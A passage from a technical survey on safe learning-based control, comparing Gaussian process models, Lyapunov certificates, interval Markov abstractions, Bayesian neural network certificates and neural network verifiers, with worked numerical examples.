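A Gaussian process model's assumptions are explicit. An engineer can check the length scale and judge whether the machine's response changes that slowly, and can plot σ to see which states lack data. But the model has no compact equation. Each prediction is a sum with one term per measured transition, so a model fitted to 500 transitions has 500 terms per output, and none of them corresponds to a mass or a friction coefficient.

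Expert knowledge can make the model easier to interpret. In *Interpretable Dynamics Models for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kaiser, Otte and colleagues use a benchmark in which a canoeist earns more reward the closer the canoe gets to a waterfall, but returns to the start after going over it. The current is fast on one side of the river and turbulent on the other. They built a model with separate Gaussian processes for the flow, the turbulence and the chance of falling. After training, an expert could check on a map of the river where the model placed each danger.

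The structure also improved returns. Random paddling earns a return of about 1.5, and a return above 2.2 indicates a good controller. The structured model reached 2.33 with 250 observations, while an ordinary Gaussian process never exceeded 2.13 with up to 5,000. An ordinary Gaussian process assumes equal noise everywhere and one cluster of outcomes per action, and neither assumption holds near a waterfall.

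### PILCO and policy search

Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO in 2011, and later work on policy search with Gaussian process models builds on it. Policy search adjusts a controller's parameters until the predicted reward stops improving. PILCO follows the usual model-based loop with a Gaussian process as the model. It predicts a distribution over states for each future step, computes the expected reward from those distributions, and changes the controller to increase it. Because the expected reward accounts for the model's uncertainty, the controller is less able to exploit errors in a single fitted function. Kaiser and colleagues credit PILCO with this advance but point out that it works only with standard Gaussian processes and particular forms of controller and reward.

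PILCO has no safety constraint. Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, adds one by predicting the probability that a new controller will respect the constraints and running the controller only if that probability is high enough. In one simulation, two cars approach a junction and the required probability is 0.9. The first five controllers in one training run failed the check and were not run. In another training run, no controller passed in 20 cycles, so there were no collisions but also no progress. Polymenakos describes this outcome as uncommon.

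This check relies on the Gaussian process's variance. Polymenakos does not bound the difference between the model and the real system, because that would require assumptions about the system.

### Verifying a Lyapunov function with a learned model

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) do make such assumptions, and they prove a result about the real system. They write the true dynamics f as a known physical model plus an unknown error, which the Gaussian process learns. Their safety property is stability. They look for a region of attraction, a set of states where a system that starts in the set stays in it and eventually settles at a target.

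**Confidence bounds.** Their central assumption is that there is a number β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β σ(x, u)

for all states x, all actions u and all rounds of learning at once. The later steps of the proof can then use the bound anywhere without adding to the chance of failure. The safety proof would work with any model that has such a bound, whatever its source.

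**The decrease condition.** Let V be a Lyapunov function and π the controller. The model does not give the exact next state, so Berkenkamp and colleagues compute an upper limit on the next value of V:

U(x) = V(μ(x, π(x))) + L_V β σ(x, π(x))

The Lipschitz constant L_V is the most that V can change per unit of distance. If U(x) is less than V(x) and the confidence bounds hold, V decreases in the real system too.

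**The grid and its margin.** No program can check infinitely many states one by one. Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and they require a larger decrease at the grid points:

U(x) < V(x) − Lτ, with L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V

L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the controller can change. Between a grid point and a state at distance τ, V(x) changes by at most L_V τ, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The margin covers both changes, so passing the check at the grid points proves that V also decreases at the states between them.

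The program then finds the largest c for which every grid point with V(x) ≤ c passes. The set of all states with V(x) ≤ c, called the certified level set, is a region of attraction. Each state in it leads to a state with a smaller V, which is also in the set, so the proof holds for all future time, unlike VELM's.

The check cannot succeed at the target, where V is already zero. Near the target, the method relies on an initial controller that engineers must already know is stable there.

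### A worked example

Suppose the controller is fixed, the mean prediction for the next state is 0.8x, the confidence half-width βσ is 0.1, and V(x) = |x|. The next value of V is then at most 0.8|x| + 0.1, so V is guaranteed to decrease only when |x| is above 0.5. Halving the half-width to 0.05 lowers this limit to 0.25.

If |x| is at most 0.5, the next state also lies within ±0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The system therefore cannot leave this inner interval, but the model alone is not enough to prove that it settles at zero.

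The grid margin makes the condition stricter. Let τ be 0.01 and suppose the true next state changes by at most 1 unit per unit change in x. The margin is then (1 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.02, and the check passes only for |x| above 0.6. With a grid ten times finer, it passes for |x| above 0.51.

The half-width also grows away from the data. Suppose it is 0.1 for |x| up to 1 and then rises by 0.6 per unit of distance. Without the grid margin, the decrease condition becomes 0.1 + 0.6(|x| − 1) < 0.2|x|, which holds up to |x| = 1.25. The learner can therefore measure at 1.2, inside the certified region. If the half-width then stays at 0.1 up to 1.2 before rising at the same rate, the certified region extends to 1.55.

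A single error range for all states would have to be large enough for the poorly known ones. At |x| = 1.5 the original half-width is 0.4, and with an error of 0.4 everywhere, the decrease is guaranteed only where |x| > 2. A bound that varies with the state makes it possible to certify the inner region first and then expand it.

### Collecting data inside the certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues let the learner try an action only if the upper limit on the next value of V is at most c. The action may increase V, but it cannot take the system out of the certified region. In the example, with c = 1.25, the learner may test an action at x = 0.6 that could push x as far as 1.2. Among the permitted state-action pairs, the learner chooses the one with the most uncertain outcome. The current controller brings the system to the chosen state and acts as the backup near the boundary.

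Under an additional assumption about the unknown function, they prove that after a finite number of measurements, the learner has found at least as many safe state-action pairs as an idealized learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of V there to within a small tolerance. The theorem applies to an algorithm whose optimization problem is intractable. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

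They tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover once the pendulum has tilted past a certain angle. The physical model had too low a mass and left out friction, so the initial controller was stable only in a small region. The improved controller was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. For V, they used the total future cost under the controller, which falls at each step by the cost of that step. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

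The experiment set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious for efficient learning. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee then holds for each state separately, not for all states together. Two standard deviations cover about 95.5 percent of cases for a normally distributed quantity, so a check of 1,000 grid points could miss the true value at about 45 of them. Many of those misses would be harmless, but the proof requires every point in the level set to pass. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method works on a pendulum, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

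### Learning without resets: a result from 2025

Many safe exploration methods return the system to a starting state between trials, which may be expensive or impossible outside a laboratory. The learner also cannot bring the system exactly to a state chosen for measurement while the dynamics are still uncertain. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with an algorithm called SageDynX.

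SageDynX plans using the set of all dynamics functions within the Gaussian process's confidence bounds. Each plan must keep the system safe under every function in this set and end in a known safe region. It must also pass through a state with large uncertainty under at least one of the functions. Every such plan yields useful data. If the real system follows the path which that function predicts, it reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there. If it strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the data recorded there correct it.

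The algorithm replans after new measurements without first going back to the safe region. To decide when to stop exploring, it compares the highest reward that any function in the set would allow with a cautious estimate of the reward from a plan that is safe under all of them. It stops once the two are close, because more exploration could then add little reward.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at all times, exploration ends after a finite number of rounds, and the final controller comes within a small tolerance of the best reward over a fixed planning horizon. The noise limits how small that tolerance can be. The theorem also requires bounded noise, a safe region in which the learner can steer between any two states, and fairly accurate knowledge of the dynamics inside that region.

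The experiments cover a simulated pendulum, a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four. The drone had to trace a heart shape despite wind, and the car had to follow a track. On both tasks, SageDynX's total deviation from the ideal path was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored before pursuing the task. Neither the drone nor the car violated a constraint. Planning one sequence of car controls took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

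The programs in these experiments were simpler than the algorithm in the theorem. They checked each plan against a finite sample of possible dynamics functions, 50 for the pendulum and 15 for the drone and the car. The theory requires an extra safety margin to cover functions outside the sample, but Prajapat and colleagues left it out and chose sample sizes that appeared to work. The drone and car models were also simpler, with the drone's a weighted sum of 21 chosen features and the car's a weighted sum of 9. Such a sum is a special case of a Gaussian process, and it resembles a SINDy library more than the flexible model that the general theory allows.

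### The assumed bound on the function's norm

The most serious objection concerns β. To calculate it, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the unknown function belongs to a space of functions built from the kernel and that its norm there is at most B. Functions in this space are weighted sums of kernel values, and the norm is large for a function that varies more, or more sharply, than the kernel suggests. With this assumption,

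β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s now bounds the measurement noise and γ is the largest amount of information that the measurements could provide about the function.

Engineers rarely know B, which is not a physical quantity like mass or top speed. A finite data set cannot confirm it, because a function with a narrow spike between two measurements can fit the data as well as a smooth one and have a much larger norm.

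Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) defend the assumption in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*. Their method also needs bounds on function norms, and they consider knowing these a reasonable minimum for safe learning when the dynamics are unknown. If the norm is unknown, they recommend overestimating it, which preserves safety but slows exploration. They leave estimating the bound during learning to future work.

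Overestimating B can severely restrict the learner. In the worked example, suppose B and the second term of β are both 2. Raising B to 4 as a precaution makes every half-width 50 percent larger. The original certified region then shrinks from 1.25 to 1.07, and the decrease is guaranteed only above 0.75. Raising B to 6 doubles the half-widths, and the check fails in every state. The learner then cannot expand beyond the region where engineers already trusted the initial controller.

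Overestimating B keeps the theorem valid, but setting β to 2 for better performance does not. Neither choice helps if the kernel is wrong. The bouncing ball's velocity jumps at the floor, and a smooth kernel's function space contains no function with a jump, so no finite B is large enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such systems by requiring continuous dynamics, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work.

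### Cost in data and dimensions

Exact Gaussian process prediction requires solving equations with an N × N matrix, where N is the number of data points. The computation grows roughly as N³, so ten times as much data requires about a thousand times as much.

A grid over the states becomes slow to check even sooner. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points, CartPole needs 100 million, and the six-variable drone needs a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a finer grid only where the check requires it. They also note that the calculation need not run in real time, because each certified controller remains safe to use while the program prepares the next one.

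Zhao and colleagues also collect their data on a grid, recording one transition at every grid point before the reinforcement learning agent starts training. A safeguard uses the resulting Gaussian process to correct the agent's actions, and they report almost no safety violations in simulation. If the grid is too coarse for their theorem, their program halves the spacing. With four state variables, each halving produces about 16 times as much data and, by the N³ rule, about 4,000 times as much computation for an exact model. The method also requires a sample from every grid state, which may be impossible to obtain on a physical machine.

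Faster software cannot remove the need for data. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case to come within ε of the best reward. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential, this number grows at least in proportion to

(s²/ε²) (B/ε)^(n/ν)

where n is the number of state variables and ν measures how smooth the functions are. If B/ε is 100 and ν is 2.5, going from two state variables to six multiplies this expression by about 1,600. For the smoother functions of the squared exponential kernel, the corresponding factor is a power of log(B/ε), which grows much more slowly.

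The main theoretical reply to the objection about dimensions is therefore that the dynamics may be smooth. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that their learning rates improve as the dynamics become smoother. For sufficiently smooth systems, their guarantee over N rounds of exploration holds with about N³ trajectories per round. Ignoring constants, 100 rounds would require a million trajectories per round, which is feasible in a simulator but not on most physical machines.

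Their own experiment used a simulated point moving in a plane, with controls defined by two angles. Under strict safety limits, the learner explored few controls, and its predictions of the other controls' safety had a mean squared error of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without limits, the error was 0.002. Far from the data, their formula gives a safety probability near zero, so most of the large errors probably came from treating safe but untested controls as unsafe. Such errors do not cause accidents, but they leave much of the system unusable.

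### Predicting many steps ahead

The formulas for μ and σ hold only when the input is known exactly. After one predicted step, the input to the next step is a distribution, and passing a normal distribution through a nonlinear function generally produces one that is not normal. At each step, PILCO replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, a technique called moment matching.

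The moment-matching approximation can hide dangerous outcomes. Polymenakos gives an example in which trajectories that start close to zero settle there, while those that start more than 1 unit away do not. As the starting state becomes more uncertain, more trajectories fail to settle, but the prediction does not reflect this. Polymenakos derives probability bounds that do widen with this uncertainty, but they take more computation. The tests on controlled systems covered only about five steps, compared with 200 in the CartPole task.

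Lyapunov verification avoids the problem because it uses only one-step predictions. But it needs a suitable Lyapunov function V, which Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in their theory.

SageDynX plans many steps ahead. It samples a whole dynamics function and uses it for an entire simulated trajectory, so it doesn't need to approximate the distribution at each step. The theory still has to account for errors that build up from step to step, as they did for the drifting vehicle. Over the 31 steps that Prajapat and colleagues plan ahead, a one-step error of e can grow to 9.6e if the controlled system multiplies differences between states by 0.9 per step, and to 182e if it multiplies them by 1.1. They acknowledge that their sample bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon when this factor is greater than 1. Other researchers convert the Gaussian process into a model with finitely many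 states, for which software can calculate probabilities over many steps.

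## The case for reducing a probabilistic model to finitely many states

Model checkers are programs that find design errors in software and circuits by examining every state of a finite model to check whether a stated property holds. A vehicle has infinitely many states because its position and speed vary continuously, so some researchers divide the states into regions and treat each region as one state of a smaller model. If the smaller model includes every behaviour of the original, it is an abstraction, and a safety proof for it also covers the original.

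Supporters of this approach fit a flexible probabilistic model of the dynamics, such as a Gaussian process, then simplify it and track the error this adds. They do not need the learned model itself to be short or readable.

The approach also lets engineers verify more detailed safety properties than staying out of a forbidden area. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) checks a simulated aircraft that must avoid an obstacle until it reaches a goal. If the aircraft enters a restricted zone on the way, it must also have at least a 95 percent chance of reaching a checkpoint. Engineers can write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and likelihood of events. Model checkers for finite probabilistic models already accept this language, so engineers don't need a new proof method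 for each requirement.

### From a learned model to probability intervals

Skovbekk and colleagues start with a Gaussian process for each action and each state variable. They divide the area of interest into regions whose boundaries follow those of the goal and the obstacles. One extra state stands for everything outside the area, and leaving the area counts as a permanent failure.

For each region and action, the software computes a set containing every next state that the mean prediction gives from that region. It also finds the largest standard deviation in the region. Combined with the confidence bound from Gaussian process theory, this standard deviation gives a minimum probability that the model error stays below any chosen size.

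Suppose the mean prediction is 0.5x, so the region from 0.6 to 0.8 maps to the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose also that, with a probability of at least 0.95, the error stays below 0.1 throughout the region.

- A goal region from 0.2 to 0.5 contains the predicted interval with 0.1 to spare on each side. The probability of moving there is between 0.95 and 1.
- A neighbouring region from 0.5 to 0.6 is 0.1 away from the predicted interval. The probability of moving there is between 0 and 0.05.
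- If a boundary cut through the predicted interval at 0.35, the regions on both sides would get the range from 0 to 1, which contains no information.

Smaller regions map to smaller intervals, so fewer of them straddle a boundary.

The result is an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and an exact probability for each move from one state to another. The interval version has only a lower and an upper limit for each probability. In Skovbekk and colleagues' setting, the measurements are noisy but the system's own dynamics are not random, so the intervals account for uncertainty about the learned function and the detail lost by grouping states.

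### Worst-case and best-case probabilities

For example, a region might have a single action that takes the system to the goal with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, takes it to the unsafe set with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and leaves it where it is with a probability between 0 and 0.2.

To find the worst case, the software looks for the least favourable probabilities that respect all three intervals and add up to 1. The goal gets its minimum of 0.7, the unsafe set gets its maximum of 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 goes to staying put. The worst-case chance of reaching the goal within one step is 0.7. Within two steps it is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and within three it is 0.777. With no limit on the number of steps, it approaches the solution of

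v = 0.7 + 0.1v

which is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In the best case, the goal gets 0.9, the unsafe set 0.05 and staying put 0.05, so the chance is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95.

For a model with many regions, the software repeats this calculation everywhere. If vₖ(q) is the worst-case probability of success within k steps from region q, then

vₖ(q) = min Σ p(q') vₖ₋₁(q')

where the sum runs over all possible next regions q' and the minimum is over all probabilities p that the intervals allow. If several actions are available, the calculation for verification also takes the worst action, so the guarantee holds whatever the controller does.

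The region's classification then depends on the required probability of reaching the goal. If the requirement is 75 percent, the region passes, because its worst case is 78 percent. If the requirement is 96 percent, the region fails, because even its best case is lower. If the requirement is 90 percent, the region is undecided. Unlike an over-approximated reachable set, the upper limit can also prove that a region fails.

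Probability intervals are especially problematic when they allow the system to stay in the same region. If a region's intervals for staying and for reaching the goal both run from 0 to 1, then in the worst case the system stays there forever. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is therefore zero, even if the real system always leaves the region.

### What the Gaussian process abstractions could verify

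*Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) combined Gaussian processes with an abstraction that accounts for the learned model's error. Skovbekk and colleagues measure how much this error reduces precision, using a linear system with two state variables. With 100 measurements, the intervals for the transition probabilities were on average 48 times as wide as those from the true equations. With 2,000 measurements, they were 16 times as wide, but the computing time rose from 2.9 to 140 seconds.

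A comparison on the same system used 500 measurements to evaluate the abstraction and polynomial barrier functions. Over five steps, the barrier method could not guarantee success from any region, while the abstraction still could from some. The barrier method also took 12 seconds, compared with 0.82 for the abstraction, because it needs a new barrier function for each starting region.

In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022), a nonlinear system with two state variables needed 16,384 regions, or 128 intervals per variable, and 38 minutes of computation. Most of that time went into bounding the next states and errors for each region, while the model checking was fast. A preprint of the paper notes that extra data can loosen these bounds, because the prediction formula grows longer and the software must search more to find equally tight limits.

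The aircraft was the largest example, with three state variables: two for position and one for heading. Skovbekk and colleagues generated 100,000 measurements and used the nearest 1,000 to model each region. They began with 280 regions and repeatedly split undecided ones that might still pass. After 12 rounds and 35 hours, there were 309,092 regions. The share of the state space that passed had risen from 21.4 to 49.3 percent, and the share that failed from 17.5 to 26.4 percent, leaving about a quarter undecided.

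The analysis exposed a weakness in the aircraft's controller. For most starting points inside the restricted zone, the analysis could not guarantee a 95 percent chance of reaching the checkpoint. Some of these points may still meet that threshold, since at least one simulated flight from an undecided region completed the task.

These abstractions are used to check behaviour, not to choose actions. According to the preprint, noisy measurements don't show exactly which region the system is in, so a controller could not reliably follow a plan that assigns an action to each region.

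### A calculated norm bound that can be too small

The intervals are only valid if B, the assumed limit on the unknown function's norm, is large enough. Skovbekk and colleagues criticize earlier work for guessing this number, since a guess strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee. They propose to calculate it as

B = (largest absolute value of f) / √(smallest value of the kernel)

over the states of interest. Engineers could bound the numerator using one known value of f and a limit on how fast f can change. This would answer the most serious objection to Gaussian process models.

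However, the formula can give a value smaller than the true norm. One counterexample uses the squared exponential kernel k with a length scale of 1, states between 0 and 1, and the function f(x) = k(x, 0) − k(x, 1). The largest absolute value of f is 0.39 and the smallest kernel value is 0.61, so the formula gives 0.51, but the true norm is √(2 − 2k(0, 1)) ≈ 0.89. The proof checks an inequality for each pair of states separately, but the theorem it relies on requires a stronger condition on all the states together. The interval construction still works for any correct B, but engineers have to obtain B another way.

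### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) apply a similar division into regions to a more flexible model, the Bayesian neural network. Instead of one fixed value for each weight, as in an ordinary neural network, it has a probability distribution over the weights, based on the data. Its predictions spread out where the data are consistent with many different networks.

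The safety property is reach-avoid: the system must reach a goal within a given number of steps without entering an unsafe state first. Wicker and colleagues calculate a lower bound on its probability by working backward from the last step. At that step, regions inside the goal have the value 1 and all others have the value 0. For each earlier step and each region outside the goal, the program does the following:

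1. It samples a set of weights from the distribution and widens it into a small box of weights.
2. It bounds every next state that the region could lead to under any weights in the box, with an allowance for noise.
3. It accepts the box if all those next states lie in regions with a certified value of at least v.
4. After many samples, it multiplies v by the total probability of the accepted boxes and by the probability that the noise stays within the allowance.

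For example, if v is 0.9, the accepted boxes have probability 0.95, and the noise allowance holds with probability 0.98, then the region's certified value is 0.84. The method produces no upper bound, so a low value may mean that a region is dangerous or only that the calculation is loose.

The same calculation can improve the controller. For each region, the program tries 100 actions and keeps the one that leads to the highest certified values. Wicker and colleagues tested this on a simulated puck with four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The puck had to reach a goal in three obstacle layouts. The learned model was a network with one layer of 50 units.

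| Layout | Controller | Success in simulation | Average certified probability | States with a certificate above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned from reward | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| One obstacle | Chosen for certification | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| Three obstacles | Learned from reward | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three obstacles | Chosen for certification | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Five triangles | Learned from reward | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
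| Five triangles | Chosen for certification | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

Choosing actions for certification raised the certified probabilities more than threefold, and the puck also succeeded more often in simulation. A controller trained only for reward may therefore be hard to certify partly because its training did not favour actions with provable outcomes. The calculations were slow. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and choosing the actions took about eight hours.

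The certificates apply to the learned distribution over networks, not to the real puck, and that distribution depends on the training method. Wicker and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples many sets of weights, with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution. On the layout with one obstacle, the average certificate for the reward-trained controller was 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.40 with variational inference. But variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, and here its uncertainty estimates were five to ten times lower. An overconfident model can therefore produce a higher certificate even if the controller is no safer.

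The model also draws new weights at every step of a trajectory, which Wicker and colleagues describe as common practice. A real machine keeps the same dynamics from one step to the next. Suppose it is unclear from the data whether a vehicle drifts 5 centimetres to the left or to the right per step. After 100 steps, the real vehicle is 5 metres off course. In the model, left and right drifts mostly cancel, and the typical deviation is half a metre. A certificate based on such a model can therefore underestimate the effect of steady errors.

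Deeper networks were harder to certify. The average certified probability fell from 0.81 with one layer of 12 units to 0.76 with two layers and 0.62 with three. Taking more weight samples raised the three-layer result to 0.87 and increased the running time by 50%. Much of the drop therefore came from the calculation rather than the model.

### The number of regions grows exponentially

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the size of Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid. Skovbekk and colleagues divided each variable of the nonlinear system into 128 intervals. At that resolution, a system with six variables would have 4.4 trillion regions. The software also has to consider moves between pairs of regions. Halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of pairs by 16 for two variables and by 4,096 for six.

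Skovbekk and colleagues point out that this growth also affects abstractions of known equations, so learning the model does not make the problem fundamentally harder, though they acknowledge that more variables also require more data. Splitting only the undecided regions, as they did for the aircraft, avoids unnecessary work on regions that have already passed or failed. Even with only three variables, the aircraft still needed more than 300,000 regions, and settling the undecided quarter would require even more.

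Wicker and colleagues certified a 48-dimensional version of the puck, but only for a single step. The puck had to reach a nearby goal that moved with it, so the program needed to consider only neighbouring regions. The certified probability was about 0.5. Over ten such steps in a row, the guaranteed probability would be about one in a thousand. Wicker and colleagues consider certifying the whole state space computationally infeasible beyond the four variables of their main experiments.

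### Verifying a compressed version of the state

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) reduce the number of variables before dividing the states into regions. They train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each state to a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the state from them. The possible compressed states make up the latent space. If this space has two dimensions, dividing it into regions takes a reasonable amount of computation, however many variables the original system has.

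Compression can put states with different futures at the same latent point. If an encoder kept a car's position and dropped its speed, a parked car and a speeding car in the same place would look identical. Reed and colleagues therefore predict a set of possible next latent points instead of a single one. They give the Gaussian process an extra input c that represents the information lost in compression. The program makes predictions for the full range of c and adds the model error bound, so the resulting set contains every possible next point.

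The finite model built from these sets has no probabilities. It contains a transition from one region to another whenever any predicted next point from the first could land in the second. A region passes only if every path from it reaches the goal without entering an unsafe region.

The encoder must also preserve the meaning of the safety property. To mark an unsafe set in the latent space, the program encodes many sample points from the set, draws the smallest convex shape around them and enlarges it by a safety margin. To mark the goal, it keeps only latent points that no state outside the goal can produce. Reed and colleagues restrict the encoder to a class of convex functions, for which the boundary of an encoded set always comes from the boundary of the original set. This restriction lets them state a confidence level for the sampling, which was at least 99.99 percent in the experiments.

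These steps make the proof sound. If a real trajectory from a region entered an unsafe state, the finite model would contain a failing path from that region, because the model includes a transition for each step of the trajectory and the unsafe state lies inside the enlarged shape. The region would therefore have failed verification.

Reed and colleagues call a latent space interpretable when the permitted area, the goal and the unsafe sets have correct counterparts in it. An engineer can then look at a two-dimensional map and see which regions are unsafe. This definition is narrower than one that requires a model whose parts a person can read and relate to the machine. The encoder is still a neural network, and its two outputs need not correspond to any physical quantity.

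The main experiment simulated a robot with 26 variables, consisting of its position in a room and 24 distance readings, which a neural network controller used to steer around obstacles. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would have produced 10²⁶ regions. In a two-dimensional latent space, the method verified about 48 percent of the volume, and building the abstraction took less than two hours on average. Both safe and unsafe real trajectories start in some of the unverified regions near an obstacle.

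This robot's state is unusually easy to compress. In a room with fixed obstacles and a fixed goal, the robot's position determines all 24 distance readings, so only two of the 26 variables are independent. The latent map resembled a flipped and rescaled floor plan. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds that can vary independently, and the experiment gives no evidence that two numbers could replace them.

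Reed and colleagues compressed one system from its true three variables to two. They verified almost the entire latent space, whereas the same kind of abstraction in the original three dimensions failed because slow-moving states appeared able to stay in place forever. But this system simply spirals in toward the goal, and there were no obstacles. When they described the same motion with six variables and added an obstacle, the verified share was 47 percent, with large differences between runs. All these percentages are shares of latent volume, which may differ from the share of real states covered.

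The guarantee also assumes that the system is free of noise and that the training data is sufficient to learn an accurate kernel. Engineers must know which states the system can reach in one step from the permitted area. They also need the norm bound B, for which Reed and colleagues refer to Skovbekk and colleagues' work. Choosing actions in the latent space is still an open problem, and the convex encoder limits how well the latent space can represent the system.

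### A proposal for world models that programs can check

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) includes the idea of a verifiable finite model in a broader research programme. A world model is a learned model of an environment, and Delgrange proposes foundation world models, which an agent would keep and reuse across many tasks. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and presents an agenda, not a working system.

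The agenda has four parts. Software would derive rewards from formal specifications, and verification would run throughout learning instead of only at the end. The agent would continually measure how much its abstraction differs from the real environment. When the agent encountered something new, a large language model would write a small world model as a program in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. Storm, an existing model checker, would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples so that the language model could correct the program.

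In one example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut that seems to offer a higher reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Storm could correctly prove that the robot avoids collisions in the model, because the model contains no forklifts. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it.

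This depends on a reliable estimate of the abstraction's error in places the robot has rarely visited. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. A program written by a language model could keep the number of states small by including only the features that matter for the task. But if the program left out the forklifts, the model checker could not detect the omission.

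## The case for neural network models with stronger verification

Supporters of neural network models argue that many systems have no short equation. They want a dynamics model as accurate as the data allow, and they adapt the verifier and the training method to it, whereas readable equations and small finite models make verification easier by leaving out detail. Wu and colleagues argue that neural networks can represent a broad range of known systems, exactly or approximately.

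A neural network needs enough data to be accurate. On the WAM robot arm, neural networks trained on about three minutes of recordings predicted the fourth recording less accurately than the short equations from symbolic regression. The case for neural models is therefore strongest where a machine or a good simulator can run for thousands of episodes.

The training method matters because two controllers with similar rewards can differ greatly in how much anyone can prove about them. Wicker and colleagues' puck was much easier to certify when the program chose the puck's actions for that purpose. Several methods below build on this idea by using the verifier's results during training.

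### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a ReLU neuron outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To find every output that a range of inputs could produce, a verifier computes a range for each neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges as inputs to the second layer, and continues to the end of the network.

Suppose a small network predicts the next state x' from the current state x with two ReLU neurons:

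h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), x' = h₁ − 2h₂

If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Combining these extremes gives a range for x' from 0 − 2 = −2 to 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is only 0 to 1, because for these inputs the formula simplifies to x' = 1 − |x|. The calculated range is four times too wide because it combines values that never occur together. For example, x' = −2 would require h₁ = 0, which occurs only at x = −1, and h₂ = 1, which occurs only at x = 1.

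Verifiers in the CROWN family reduce this padding by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so h₁ equals x + 1 exactly. The second neuron lies between the lines αx and (x + 1)/2, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines gives

0 ≤ x' ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper limit is 2. With α = 0.5, it is 1, which is exact. Wu and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which searches for good slopes automatically. It can also split the input range and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 makes the calculation exact, since h₂ is then zero on one side and equal to x on the other. A large network may have hundreds of neurons that switch on or off within the input range, and each one doubles the number of possible on/off combinations.

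### Why the bounds loosen over repeated steps

A safety proof has to apply the model many times. If the verifier uses simple ranges in the two-neuron example, it computes a range of −2 to 2 for the first step, −4 to 3 for the second, and −6 to 4 for the third, while the true state stays between 0 and 1 after the first step. The ranges grow because each step starts from the previous step's range, which is already too wide, and widens it further.

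Better bounds on the individual neurons do not fully solve the problem when there are several state variables. For example, if a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step and starts from a square set of states centered on the origin, the reachable set is always a square of the same size. But an upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the verifier draws a new box around the previous one at every step, after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true reachable set, even with exact arithmetic.

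The verifier can avoid the intermediate boxes by treating several steps as one deep network. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) explain in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that this gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. The combined network also gets deeper with every step, so twenty steps of a model with two hidden layers contain at least 40 hidden layers, not counting the controller. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of splits, the bounds are looser on a deeper network.

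According to Nath and colleagues, verification of this kind works for controllers with a few hundred neurons, while modern motion planners can have millions of parameters. They therefore use the large planner to propose a path and a tracking controller with at most about 100 neurons to follow it. Once the path is fixed, the verifier only has to bound the tracking controller and the dynamics. They prepare a library of verified paths in advance, so the robot's behaviour stays close to the large planner's when a suitable safe path is available. They tested the approach on simulated drones and ground robots and on a real wheeled robot.

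### SPICE: a linear approximation around the current state

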